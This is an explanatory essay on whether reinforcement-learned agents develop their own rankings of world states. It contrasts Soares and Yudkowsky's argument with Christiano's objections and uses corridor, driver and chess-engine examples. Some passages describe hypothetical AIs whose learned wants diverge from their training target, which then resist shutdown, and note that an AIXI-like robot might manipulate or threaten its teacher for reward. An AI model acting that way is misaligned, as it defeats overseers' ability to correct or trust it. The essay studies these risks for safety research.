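# Do capable reinforcement-learned agents come to rank states of the world?

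## The question, the terms and what would count as a genuine ranking

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn higher scores. Developers have used RL to make game-playing programs, robot controllers and, most recently, the most capable language models. AI safety researchers disagree about whether RL on hard tasks produces systems that rank states of the world, meaning that they treat some ways things could be as better than others and steer towards the better ones. Some expect such a ranking to emerge whether or not anyone intended it. Others expect no ranking unless a programmer writes one in or the training specifically selects for one.

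Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about advanced AI, hold the first view. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect that making AIs capable of sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. By "want" they mean reliably steering towards certain outcomes, with or without feelings. Soares (2023) had gone further in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, arguing that an AI that mastered long, obstacle-ridden tasks without more of this wanting would be a contradiction, or "at least an extreme surprise". A commenter on that essay predicted the reverse, that AIs would manage such tasks "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". The question matters because an agent that ranks outcomes in a way nobody chose may treat the people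 who try to correct it as obstacles.

### A corridor with a reward at one end

A simple example is an agent in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 2 and can step left or right. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run; every other step earns 0. At first the agent moves at random. Whenever it reaches cell 5, the algorithm makes the steps that led there a little more likely. After enough runs, the agent walks right from every cell.

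The reward is the number the programmer attached to cell 5. It shapes the agent, but the trained agent doesn't have to contain any representation of it. If the reward is removed after training, the agent still walks right. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. Here the policy amounts to stepping right four times, while in a modern agent it is a neural network.

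Many RL algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of how much future reward will follow from each state. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The value of a cell is then the reward for the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the cell that step leads to, which gives 1 for cell 4, 0.9 for cell 3, 0.81 for cell 2 and 0.729 for cell 1. These values order the cells, but an ordering counts as a ranking in the sense at issue only if it guides what the agent does. The value function sometimes plays that role, but some algorithms use it only during training, to judge which actions to reinforce, and the finished policy runs without it.

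Systems differ in how much of this the programmer builds in. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes two cases in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). In what he calls model-based RL, the programmer writes separate parts into the source code: a world model that predicts what each action would lead to, a value function, and a procedure that picks actions with good predicted results. The agent plans because the programmer built that in, though its goal is still generally not "maximise the reward signal". In model-free RL, training adjusts the policy without those parts. Planning may still appear inside the network, and if it does, its goal may or may not match the reward.

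Language models mostly fall into the model-free class. A developer first trains the network to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, then applies RL. In one form of RL, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and those predictions serve as the reward. In another, the model works through mathematics problems, programming jobs or computer tasks that can run to hundreds of steps, and a program checks whether the answer is right or the software runs. The policy is the whole network, the observation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. Developers don't add a list of good and bad outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless see the effect they predict in OpenAI's o1, an early model of this kind. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve generic puzzles and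 that its driven behaviour came automatically.

### States, histories and actions

"State" has a technical meaning in RL that is easily confused with "world state". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that the field's standard model of an environment treats a state as information sufficient for predicting the next reward and the next state. That information may include a record of the past. A world state, by contrast, is how things are at one moment, regardless of how they came about. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions up to a given moment.

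An agent that ranks world states might prefer being in cell 5 to being in cell 1, however it got there. An agent that ranks histories might prefer reaching cell 5 without ever having touched cell 1, so it can rank two runs differently even if they end in the same state. A third agent may merely favour stepping right, regardless of where the step takes it. All three walk right when started in cell 2 of the five-cell corridor, so their training behaviour doesn't distinguish them.

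In the discussion of his essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from other preferences. An agent with a preference over future states judges a plan by the state of the world after the plan has been carried out, especially long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. His example is "going to the football game", which includes what one does now, what one expects during the match and what comes of it. A commenter asked about an agent that wants diamonds during the age of the stars and paperclips afterwards. Byrnes still counts this as a preference purely over future states, because caring about several later dates is different from caring about one's own conduct in the meantime.

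A reward function can itself express an ordering. Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023, as Abel and colleagues report, that a reward function of the standard kind can capture a set of preferences if and only if they obey five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that every pair of outcomes be compared, even a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. So the designer who writes down a reward function commits to an ordering, but the agent trained on it may end up with that ordering, a different one, or none.

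### Five tests

Judging whether an agent has its own ranking requires criteria that a habit would not meet. These five are working criteria, not a universally accepted definition.

1. The choices sort outcomes, not actions. Lengthen the corridor to nine cells and put the agent down in cell 7. A habit of stepping right carries it away from cell 5; an agent that ranks cell 5 highest turns round.
2. One ordering predicts choices in situations the agent was not trained on. If it takes A over B and B over C, it should take A over C the first time it meets that pair.
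3. The agent finds new means when its usual path is blocked. Put a wall between cells 3 and 4 and open a side passage, and the agent should use the passage.
4. Something inside the network carries the ordering, and changing it changes the choice. If an experimenter finds the activity that stands for "cell 5 is the target" and overwrites it with the pattern for cell 1, the agent should walk left.
5. The ordering stays when the instructions change. Send the agent on errands elsewhere, and it should still favour cell 5 wherever the errand leaves it a choice.

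Soares's notion of wanting is close to the third test. On his account, a system wants something if it keeps reorienting towards that target whatever gets in its way. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a related definition from Kenton and colleagues, on which agents are systems that would change their policy if they knew that their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, if the corridor agent learned that its controls had been swapped, it should press the other button. A failure here is hard to interpret, because the agent may have no ranking, or it may have one and be too inept to find the passage.

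The fourth test guards against the opposite error, since a big enough table of memorised reactions could pass any finite set of behavioural trials. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) similarly look at both internal representations and dispositions to act when they examine whether language models have beliefs and desires.

The fifth test is in dispute. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the thread under Soares's essay that language models already work around obstacles when asked to achieve something. If that is all wanting means, he wrote, "you can control what it wants by giving it a different prompt", but arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people cannot control. A defender of Soares replied that an AI that wants whatever its prompt specifies would be "super safe, but it would still count as wanting things".

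Both positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions. The fifth test is mainly about where a ranking came from. If the ordering changes whenever the prompt does, the prompt supplied it, and the case is poor evidence that training creates rankings on its own. Even then, one could describe the agent as having a single fixed ranking with "the instructions get carried out" at the top. Choices that the instructions don't cover therefore provide clearer evidence. Another participant in the thread sided with Christiano about the models of 2023, but added that the reassurance would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from RL instead of from imitating people or from human engineering.

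### The intentional stance, and a way to calculate it

The behavioural tests draw heavily on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a method of prediction called the intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that if this method yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, and that having them consists of nothing more than being predictable in this way.

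The second test is meant to prevent everything from qualifying as an agent that ranks states of the world. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which one could say stays put because it desires to be at the centre of the civilised world. He rules it out because this story doesn't help anyone predict what the lectern will do; people already knew that and chose the desire to fit. Similarly, an ordering inferred from an agent's past choices is weak evidence of a ranking until it predicts new choices.

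Dennett would say that the fourth test follows from the others. A thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold has almost no content, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the thermostat were given eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition would reduce the number of interpretations that fit its inner workings, until in practice only one remained. On this account, versatile behaviour already severely constrains what is inside the system. Whether that holds for neural networks is an empirical question, which is a reason to keep the fourth test separate.

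Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a stretch of behaviour. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a utility function (a ranking expressed in numbers) together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

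P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g),

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the candidate goals, and M_d is the same average over all the candidate devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons. The agent explanations had just four possible goals, one per balloon. The device explanations covered every rule that reacts to the last move and the kind of cell ahead, about 10^14 rules in all. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. It also strongly favoured the device explanation when the triangle followed walls, even though "it wants to avoid walls" sounds natural. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured the agent explanation by roughly 900 to one. It also favoured the agent explanation when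 the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 needed, so it can attribute a goal to inefficient behaviour.

One run bears on the demand for a single ordering, because the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When the calculation allowed occasional changes of goal, it overwhelmingly favoured the agent explanation, but when it required one goal throughout, it favoured the device explanation. The result depends on which hypotheses the observer includes, and Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling the probability subjective. Their method also looks only at behaviour. They remark that the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is purely reactive when it plays without search, yet "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than its numerical weights do. Their approach would count the network as an agent regardless of its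 internal workings.

Both works favour judgements of degree. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett for AI safety researchers, also argues that the useful debate is about how much sense it makes to treat a given system as an agent. An agent that passes three of the tests has more of a ranking than one that passes none, though which tests it passes also matters.

### Three meanings of "more capable"

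Whether capable agents come to rank states also depends on what "capable" means. It can mean that the agent acts over a longer horizon, with more steps or sub-goals between an action and its intended result, as in a corridor of five thousand cells with locked doors. It can mean that the agent can pursue a wider range of goals, such as reaching any cell someone names. Or it can mean that the model is larger or stronger, with more parameters, more training or better scores across tasks. An agent can be capable in one of these senses without being capable in the others. A chess program looks many moves ahead but only plays to win at chess, while a large language model may answer questions on every subject, one short reply at a time.

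Soares's argument is about how long the tasks are. In the discussion of his essay, one participant asked Christiano whether he thought the driver was general competence instead. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports an attempt to find simpler skills behind success on long tasks, including persistence and adaptability. Scores on one simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. That correlation fits Soares's picture of a system that succeeds by recovering from surprises, but it would also appear if stronger models were simply better at both tests, which makes the participant's question hard to settle.

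## A driver who memorises turns and a driver with a map: the argument that hard tasks produce goals

Soares wrote his 2023 essay in response to people who said that language models had turned out not to want very much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. He replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact". He expected AIs to show more wanting when they became good at long tasks. He called the essay vague and its point almost tautological.

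*Learning to Want*, the third chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, discusses the same idea, and *The Road to Wanting*, an essay in the book's online supplement, proposes a mechanism. Together, these works give an argument with four premises.

1. Hard tasks contain obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. An agent with a fixed list of responses fails when it meets an obstacle that isn't on the list.
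3. An agent succeeds if it predicts what its actions would lead to and chooses among them by evaluating the outcomes.
4. Training strengthens whatever succeeds.

If all four hold, training on hard tasks tends to produce agents that evaluate outcomes and steer towards the ones they rate highly. This argument is about getting things done rather than consistency, unlike the older "money pump" argument that a trader could drain money from an agent with inconsistent preferences.

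Soares's essay supplies the first two premises. In it, he draws a conclusion only about the AI's behaviour and makes no claim about what goes on inside it. The third premise, which is about the AI's internal workings, comes mainly from the book's supplement.

The longer a task is, the more likely it is that a surprise will ruin a fixed plan. Suppose a task has 100 steps, with a 5% chance of such a surprise at each step. The plan then works with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An agent that recovers from nine surprises in ten fails at only 0.5% of steps, so it finishes about 61% of the time. If it recovers from 99 in a hundred, it finishes about 95% of the time. Recovering means getting back on course for the same target. As Soares points out, an agent that switched to a new target at every obstacle wouldn't reliably reach any of them.

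Writing down every response in advance soon becomes impossible. In an earlier comment quoted in the 2023 discussion, Soares imagined trying to turn a biologist into a written plan, with an instruction for each way each experiment might come out. If every experiment has two possible results, twenty successive experiments give 2^20 branches, about a million. Many branches would also require ideas that nobody has until a surprising result comes in. Soares concluded that a reasoner is a compressed plan, since "do some science and digest the results" replaces all the branches.

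### From a thermostat to a driver

Yudkowsky and Soares build up to the third premise with a series of increasingly flexible systems. They start with a rock, which rolls downhill and stops in the first ravine. If an object kept changing course to avoid ravines until it reached the bottom of the mountain, they would say it behaved as though it wanted to be lower.

A thermostat does something slightly like this. It turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F, which keeps a house within that range in many kinds of weather. The simplest thermostats don't represent the temperature as a number. They contain two strips of different metals, welded together, which bend as they warm up and trip a switch. A thermostat can't predict, search for alternatives or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running however hot the house gets. An engineer chose the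 range and foresaw what the heater would do, but the thermostat doesn't contain that forecast.

The golden digger wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of its burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, however, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. The version of the story that later spread among computer scientists left out this second colony.

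Yudkowsky and Soares say that the second wasp acted as though it had learned from failure. They also admit that slightly less rigid reflexes could have produced the same behaviour, and that nobody can read the wasp's neurons to check. The third test is whether an agent finds new means when its usual path is blocked. This test is limited because an agent can get round one obstacle without evaluating outcomes.

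The beaver has a far larger brain than a wasp or a spider. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it may treat a leak as something to stop by whatever means work, and that it may picture what adding twigs in a given place would do. If the first twigs are rotten and snap, it may learn to avoid similar-looking ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't beaver experts and are speculating, so the beaver illustrates the third premise but adds little evidence for it.

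The last example compares two drivers. One memorises rules such as "sharp left at the gas station", while the other learns the street map and can plot a route between any two points. The second driver copes with new trips much sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares think training favours the same shift in an AI, from memorised responses towards a world model, a search through possible plans and a way to evaluate each plan's outcome.

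They expect this shift to be gradual. If flexible thinking were useless until an animal reached the human level, they argue, mice would have kept spider-sized brains and saved the energy. Mice have bigger brains, so even a little planning must be worth the energy it uses. As training reinforces more of this machinery, behaviour looks more and more like wanting. The mouse is decent evidence that a little flexibility is useful, but weaker evidence about rankings, because a brain could get better at reaching whatever it is after at the moment without settling on a particular goal.

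### A town with a hundred junctions

In a town whose streets form a grid of 10 by 10 junctions, a driver who always goes to the same place can memorise one turn for each of the other 99 junctions. A driver who may have to go anywhere needs 99 turns for each of 100 destinations, or 9,900 turns. A map that serves every destination has 180 street segments, from 10 rows of 9 and 10 columns of 9.

| What the driver must cope with | Turns to memorise | Segments on the map |
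|---|---|---|
| One destination | 99 | 180 |
| Two destinations | 198 | 180 |
| All 100 destinations | 9,900 | 180 |
| One destination, with any one segment closed | 17,820 | 180 |
| One destination, with any two segments closed | about 1.6 million | 180 |

For a single destination, the table of turns is smaller than the map, and quicker to use because the driver with the map still has to work out a route. With two or more destinations the map is smaller, and with a hundred it is smaller by a factor of 55. A wide range of destinations therefore favours the map, an intuition that recent theorems on world models make precise. A single difficult destination may not favour it, because even a long route to a remote junction needs only one table entry per junction, and the driver can look each one up without thinking ahead.

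Even for a single destination, a map is better than a memorised table of turns if enough can go wrong on the way. Road closures show this, and they are the part of the example closest to Soares's argument. If any one of the 180 segments might be closed, a complete table needs a separate set of 99 turns for each closure. If any two might be closed at once, it also needs a set for each of the 16,110 possible pairs. A driver with a map crosses out the closed segments and plans again.

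Besides a full table and a map, the driver has a third option, which is to keep the table of 99 turns and add one rule: at a barrier, go one block sideways and carry on. Whether this works depends on the table. Suppose the table leads the driver first to the destination's street and then along it. If the driver goes one block north to avoid a barrier, the table's entry for the new junction is to go one block south, back to the barrier. This can go on forever, as it nearly did with Fabre's first wasp. If the table leads the driver to the right avenue first and the right street second, the same sideways step gets past the barrier.

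In a perfectly regular grid, an even shorter solution, "drive to the destination's avenue, then to its street", covers all 9,900 cases without a map or any planning. Rivers and one-way streets would break this rule in a real town, though it might still work across most of the town. A neural network can learn many partial rules like this one, so the failure of a fixed list of turns doesn't by itself show that the network has learned to plan.

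During a trip, the driver with the map ranks places by how close they are to the destination. If junctions are numbered by avenue and street and the destination is (10, 10), then (9, 9) is two blocks away and (2, 2) is sixteen, so (9, 9) is the better place to be. For a trip to (1, 1), the order is reversed. The driver uses the same map and planning method on both trips, and only the destination has changed.

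On any one trip, this driver passes the first three tests. The driver ranks places rather than turns, a single ranking predicts the driver's choices at junctions they have never visited, and the driver takes a detour when a road is closed. The driver also passes the fourth test, but only because the example assumes that changing the destination in the driver's head changes the route. The driver fails the fifth test because a new instruction brings a new ranking.

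Having many destinations is a good reason to learn the map, but it complicates the argument that hard tasks produce goals. It is also a reason not to keep a fixed destination, since the next passenger will name a different one. A driver who always goes to the same place has to remember where it is, but may need only 99 memorised turns instead of a map. To produce both planning and a fixed aim, training has to combine one lasting target with more obstacles than any table of memorised responses could cover. Soares's long tasks roughly fit this description, although a developer who trains one model on thousands of different tasks also gives it thousands of destinations.

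### Wanting something other than the training target

Soares makes a second claim, which he says he argues for even less. An AI that learns to want things in order to do well in training doesn't have to want what its developers were training it for. He thinks an exact match is very unlikely and expects "a tangled web of correlates".

His example is human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and in their environment, pursuing those things led to many descendants. Aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to spread their genes. The invention of birth control would have proved the aliens wrong. One commenter doubted that attentive aliens would have made this mistake, because people have long tried to prevent pregnancy. The Kahun Papyrus, an Egyptian medical text from around 1850 BCE, contains recipes for contraceptives. If the commenter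 is right, the wants still don't match the target, but a careful observer could notice the mismatch early, which would help people who test AIs before releasing them.

In the town, a mismatch could arise if every training trip ended at a bakery with a red awning at junction (7, 3). Drivers who aimed for the bakery, the junction or red awnings would all get there and earn the same score. Training couldn't favour one aim over the others until the bakery moved or changed its awning. All three drivers could be equally good at avoiding roadworks, so a driver's skill doesn't reveal which aim the driver has.

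Soares concludes from the two claims that a developer may discover that an AI is pursuing neither its training target nor the target given to it afterwards. By then, he argues, the AI will be very good at overcoming obstacles, including attempts to shut it down. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay that responds to the book, grants "real force" to the worry that training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives, but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

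The second claim depends on the first. An awning can mislead only a driver who keeps the same destination in mind from one trip to the next. A driver who waits for the passenger to name a destination could still learn something slightly wrong, such as going wherever the passenger seems pleased to go, but that would be a different kind of mistake.

### Asking for one action at a time

Christiano's main objection in the 2023 discussion concerned systems that answer questions. If a system is very good at saying which action would produce the most X, that alone doesn't show that it wants X. He suggested asking it about Y and seeing whether it still pushes towards X. If it gives a good answer about Y, it has a method for working out which actions lead to which outcomes, and it may not want anything in the sense that matters for AI risk.

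A navigation app finds routes to any address and recalculates after a wrong turn, but people don't generally think it prefers one destination to another.

Soares's earlier comment about the biologist contains an answer. The world is too unpredictable for a question-answering system to give a complete plan at the start, so it would fail at a hard task unless it did one of two things. It could recommend running another reasoner as events unfold, but then that reasoner would be the worry. Or it could ask for new observations and recommend one small action at a time, in which case Soares thinks it is false comfort to say that the system only answers questions.

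Another participant didn't see the problem with the last option. People could ask "which action now?" at each step, and asking a hundred times didn't seem very different from asking once. Developers could also train a system this way. For example, if an AI works on a six-month project, a person could review each hour of its work and rate how promising it looks for the project. Training would then favour actions that look good to the reviewer. An AI trained like this seemed to him much less likely to want the result six months away than to want a good rating for the current hour. He accepted that it might perform worse, because reviewers misjudge things, but noted that waiting months for every score would be very expensive.

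That example is a serious problem for the fourth premise as people usually state it. Training strengthens whatever earns the score, and the developer decides what to score. It is much less clear whether the developer still has that freedom when a program scores only the final result of a long job.

Supporters of Soares had a different reply to Christiano, which considered the whole system rather than the model alone. Developers often put a language model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model an objective, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, reports the result and prompts it again. One participant compared the model to a calculator, which has no preferences about the outside world but could be built into a larger machine that does. Likewise, a model with no aims could be part of a system that persistently pursues one. The participant, who was trying to state Soares's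 side fairly and didn't fully share it, added that harder problems create pressure to give the whole system more freedom to act.

I think this reply succeeds for behaviour and leaves the origin of the aim untouched.

A person typed the objective into the scaffold, and in 2023 anyone could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. One participant compared such a system to a company in which a manager with long-term plans keeps redirecting an employee who thinks only about the current job. Another answered that companies run on wanting at every level, because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. The first agreed that some wanting was involved but doubted that it had to be long-term, and thought that how far ahead it looked mattered a great deal for how dangerous it was.

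Christiano did expect more powerful AIs to be more likely to have wants, but he attributed this to their general competence and saw no special role for long tasks. He thought a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently goes along with it.

In the town example, his suggestion is to look at the fare. A driver who serves a hundred destinations has no reason to prefer any of them, but every completed trip pays. If training gives such a driver a lasting aim, the fare is a natural candidate. Varied training could then remove a fixed ranking of destinations while encouraging a fixed ranking based on fares, so it wouldn't guarantee that the passenger stays in control.

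### A prediction about novels

Several people asked what would count as evidence. Christiano wanted an example of a task that AIs couldn't do until they wanted things, and suspected that Soares would still be writing the same essay after AIs had made research ten times faster. One participant suggested on Soares's behalf that the threshold might be wants as strong as a human's, and that AIs speeding up research tenfold on their own would meet it. Another expected any AI that could reliably trade on its own account to have wants.

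One commenter predicted that AIs would manage long tasks without goals that hold across situations. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs could write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with a random novel from an American bookstore, and an 85% chance that, if so, AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together, these imply about a 60% chance that tool-like AIs could write such novels by that date. The commenter expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that explicitly prompt for it.

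The date has passed, but the second part of the prediction can't be scored as written, because the commenter admitted to having no definition of "tool-like" that Soares would accept. One reply said the disagreement was almost entirely about that definition. Another participant proposed calling a system tool-like if it isn't useful to describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and if a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to contain a powerful optimiser that resists correction. The participant thought that most language models trained only to predict text meet this standard, but that agents trained by RL with rare or distant rewards don't. Long tasks tend to provide rewards of this kind, so this is a notable concession from someone sceptical of Soares's argument.

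Fiction may also be a poor test. Christiano pointed out that a writer can produce foreshadowing by deciding the ending, writing it down and then planting hints, which turns one long task into several short ones. *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction* reports that AI can apparently outdo professional writers at very short stories, at least with undemanding readers. The essay mostly attributes this to the poor quality of the professionals' stories and notes that novels require very different skills. Success at very short stories is therefore weak evidence for or against either half of the prediction.

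### Which premise carries the weight

The first premise is hard to deny for real-world work, though people disagree about which tasks are hard enough. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical response to the book, discusses a related paper from Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arguing that certain tasks require a certain level of goal-directedness. The response accepts that the reasoning is coherent but expresses very different intuitions about which tasks people need AIs to do, and admits that neither side can offer much more than comparisons. The second premise is true of lists, but a network can learn rules that are much more flexible than a list.

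The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and in particular on the phrase "evaluating the outcomes". An agent might evaluate outcomes by how well they serve its current target, as the driver with the map and a navigation app both do. The arithmetic of closed roads gives a good reason to expect this from any agent that succeeds at long, surprising tasks. Alternatively, an agent might apply one evaluation everywhere, including where nobody has given it a target. Soares's warning about shutdown is most worrying for this second kind of agent, but nothing in the town example requires an agent to work that way.

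To get from temporary targets to a lasting one, the argument needs a further claim about training. Something must stay constant across the tasks, the agent must have to supply it itself, and pursuing it must help. Training a language model by RL partly fits this description. The prompt usually states the task, which leaves little for the model to supply, but the score rewards success every time. We can't tell from the argument alone which of these has the greater effect.

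Human wants are similarly mixed. One participant in the 2023 discussion said that some of their goals, such as eating and staying warm, had lasted since birth, while many others formed and dissolved without resisting change. They compared these to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Someone replied that the owner probably wanted money or status all along and never cared about pies for their own sake. The first participant doubted that all wants come from such fixed goals, and guessed that wants that change with experience might be more basic and more likely to appear in AIs.

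## Chess programs and planners whose ranking was written in

In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue ranked chess positions because its engineers had written the ranking into it. Systems like this are the natural starting point for the view opposed to Soares's, which holds that a system has a ranking because somebody built it in.

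Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of Deep Blue's builders, list a complex evaluation function among the reasons for its success, along with special search chips, many processors working in parallel and a database of grandmaster games. An evaluation function gives each position a score, which is higher if the position looks better for the machine. The program searches several moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the highest score if the opponent chooses the replies that are worst for the machine.

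Suppose the machine can move a rook, a knight or a pawn, and the opponent has two replies to each. The resulting positions score +5 and −9 after the rook move, +1 and +2 after the knight move, and −3 and −4 after the pawn move. The worst cases are −9, +1 and −4, so the machine moves the knight. Putting a minus sign in front of the evaluation function, without changing the search, makes the machine use the same skill to try to lose. It now looks for low original scores and assumes that the opponent aims for high ones. The highest original scores after the three moves are +5, +2 and −3, so it moves the pawn.

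Deep Blue does well on the five tests. It ranks positions rather than moves, and it uses a single function to choose moves even in positions nobody has played before. If the opponent blocks one line of attack, the search looks for another, and editing the numbers in the function changes the move it chooses. Its aim can't be changed by instruction during a game, but only because it doesn't take instructions. However, its ranking covers very little of the world, since it ignores everything outside the game, such as whether the opponent is ill.

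### AIXI, which ranks every possible future

AIXI is a mathematical agent that can deal with any environment a computer could simulate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its choice of action in one line:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

At each step k, the agent takes an action a_k and receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, until the final step m. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. Each q is a computer program that might be generating the agent's experience, U is the machine that runs it, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The alternating maxima and sums represent a plan in which the agent chooses the best action, averages over the possible observations and rewards, and repeats this for each later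 step.

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which makes the shorter one 80% likely. Going left earns 1 if the shorter program is correct, going right earns 3 if the longer one is, and either move earns nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI goes left. If a later observation contradicts the shorter program, AIXI drops it and would go right if it faced the same choice again.

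AIXI ranks futures by the reward they deliver, which isn't quite the same as ranking world states. The agent receives reward from outside, as part of what it perceives, so it ranks two very different worlds equally if they deliver the same reward. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening its teacher to get more reward among the things a robot with an AIXI brain might do in human society.

Hutter defined AIXI to maximise reward, so its alarming ranking isn't evidence that intelligence produces one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the related measure of intelligence is expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. AIXI is by definition the most intelligent possible agent on this measure, but no computer can run it exactly. Programmers have built approximations, one of which learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker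 without knowing the rules beforehand. Like AIXI, it searches a tree of possible futures for reward because it was programmed to.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and playing without search

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learns what Deep Blue's engineers wrote by hand. It plays against itself, and a neural network learns to estimate who will win from a given position and which moves deserve attention. Its successor MuZero doesn't even start with the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe how it works:

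- A representation function turns what the program has observed into an internal state.
- A dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state.
- A prediction function reads off two things from an internal state: the promising moves and the expected final result.

A search procedure combines these predictions by trying out sequences of moves inside the learned model. It runs 800 simulations for each move in board games and 50 in Atari games, exploring the sequences that look good more often. During training, the network learns to match the actual results and the output of the search. MuZero reached AlphaZero's superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi.

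The programmers supplied less than Deep Blue's engineers did, but they still scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and wrote the search that looks for high scores. Training then extended this scoring to an enormous number of other positions.

The search is partly dispensable once training is over. MuZero still played Atari games well when Schrittwieser and colleagues had it choose moves from its policy network alone, and they suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network that learned in the AlphaZero manner and plays at grandmaster level without search. BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100, though that rating is well below grandmaster level. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks trained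 without reinforcement learning to predict the scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to moves. The best of them reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, also without search.

| System | Who ordered wins, draws and losses, or their equivalent | Source of the scores for everything else | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Its engineers | Its engineers | Programmed |
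| AIXI | Whoever supplies the reward | A calculation over all possible futures | Part of the definition |
| AlphaZero and MuZero in board games | Their programmers | Training | Programmed |
| BT4's policy network alone | Its programmers, for training | No separate score enters the choice | None |

So an agent can play superb chess without a programmed search over ranked positions, but it may still contain a ranking. The Stockfish-trained network gives every legal move a score, and BT4's network could contain something similar that isn't visible in its source code. Researchers have found a puzzle-solving network that learned to plan without a programmed search.

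### An ordering that training can throw away

Many RL agents don't search, even during training, and some use their value function only during training, to judge the policy's actions. To judge an action, the algorithm adds the reward for that step to the discounted value of the new state, then subtracts the value of the old one.

In the corridor with five cells, cell 2 has a value of 0.81 and cell 1 a value of 0.729. A step left from cell 2 gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.15, so the algorithm makes that step less likely. A step right gives zero because the result matches the value function's estimate. These values rank the cells, but they fail the fourth test because changing them after training doesn't affect what the agent does. The programmer can reverse their order or delete them, and the agent will still walk right.

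*Two notions of a goal* makes the same point more generally. If training stops before the agent is deployed, the deployed agent chooses actions without learning from reward. However, deleting the value function may remove less than it seems to, because the policy and the value function often share most of one network, and the shared part may keep what it learned about good and bad states.

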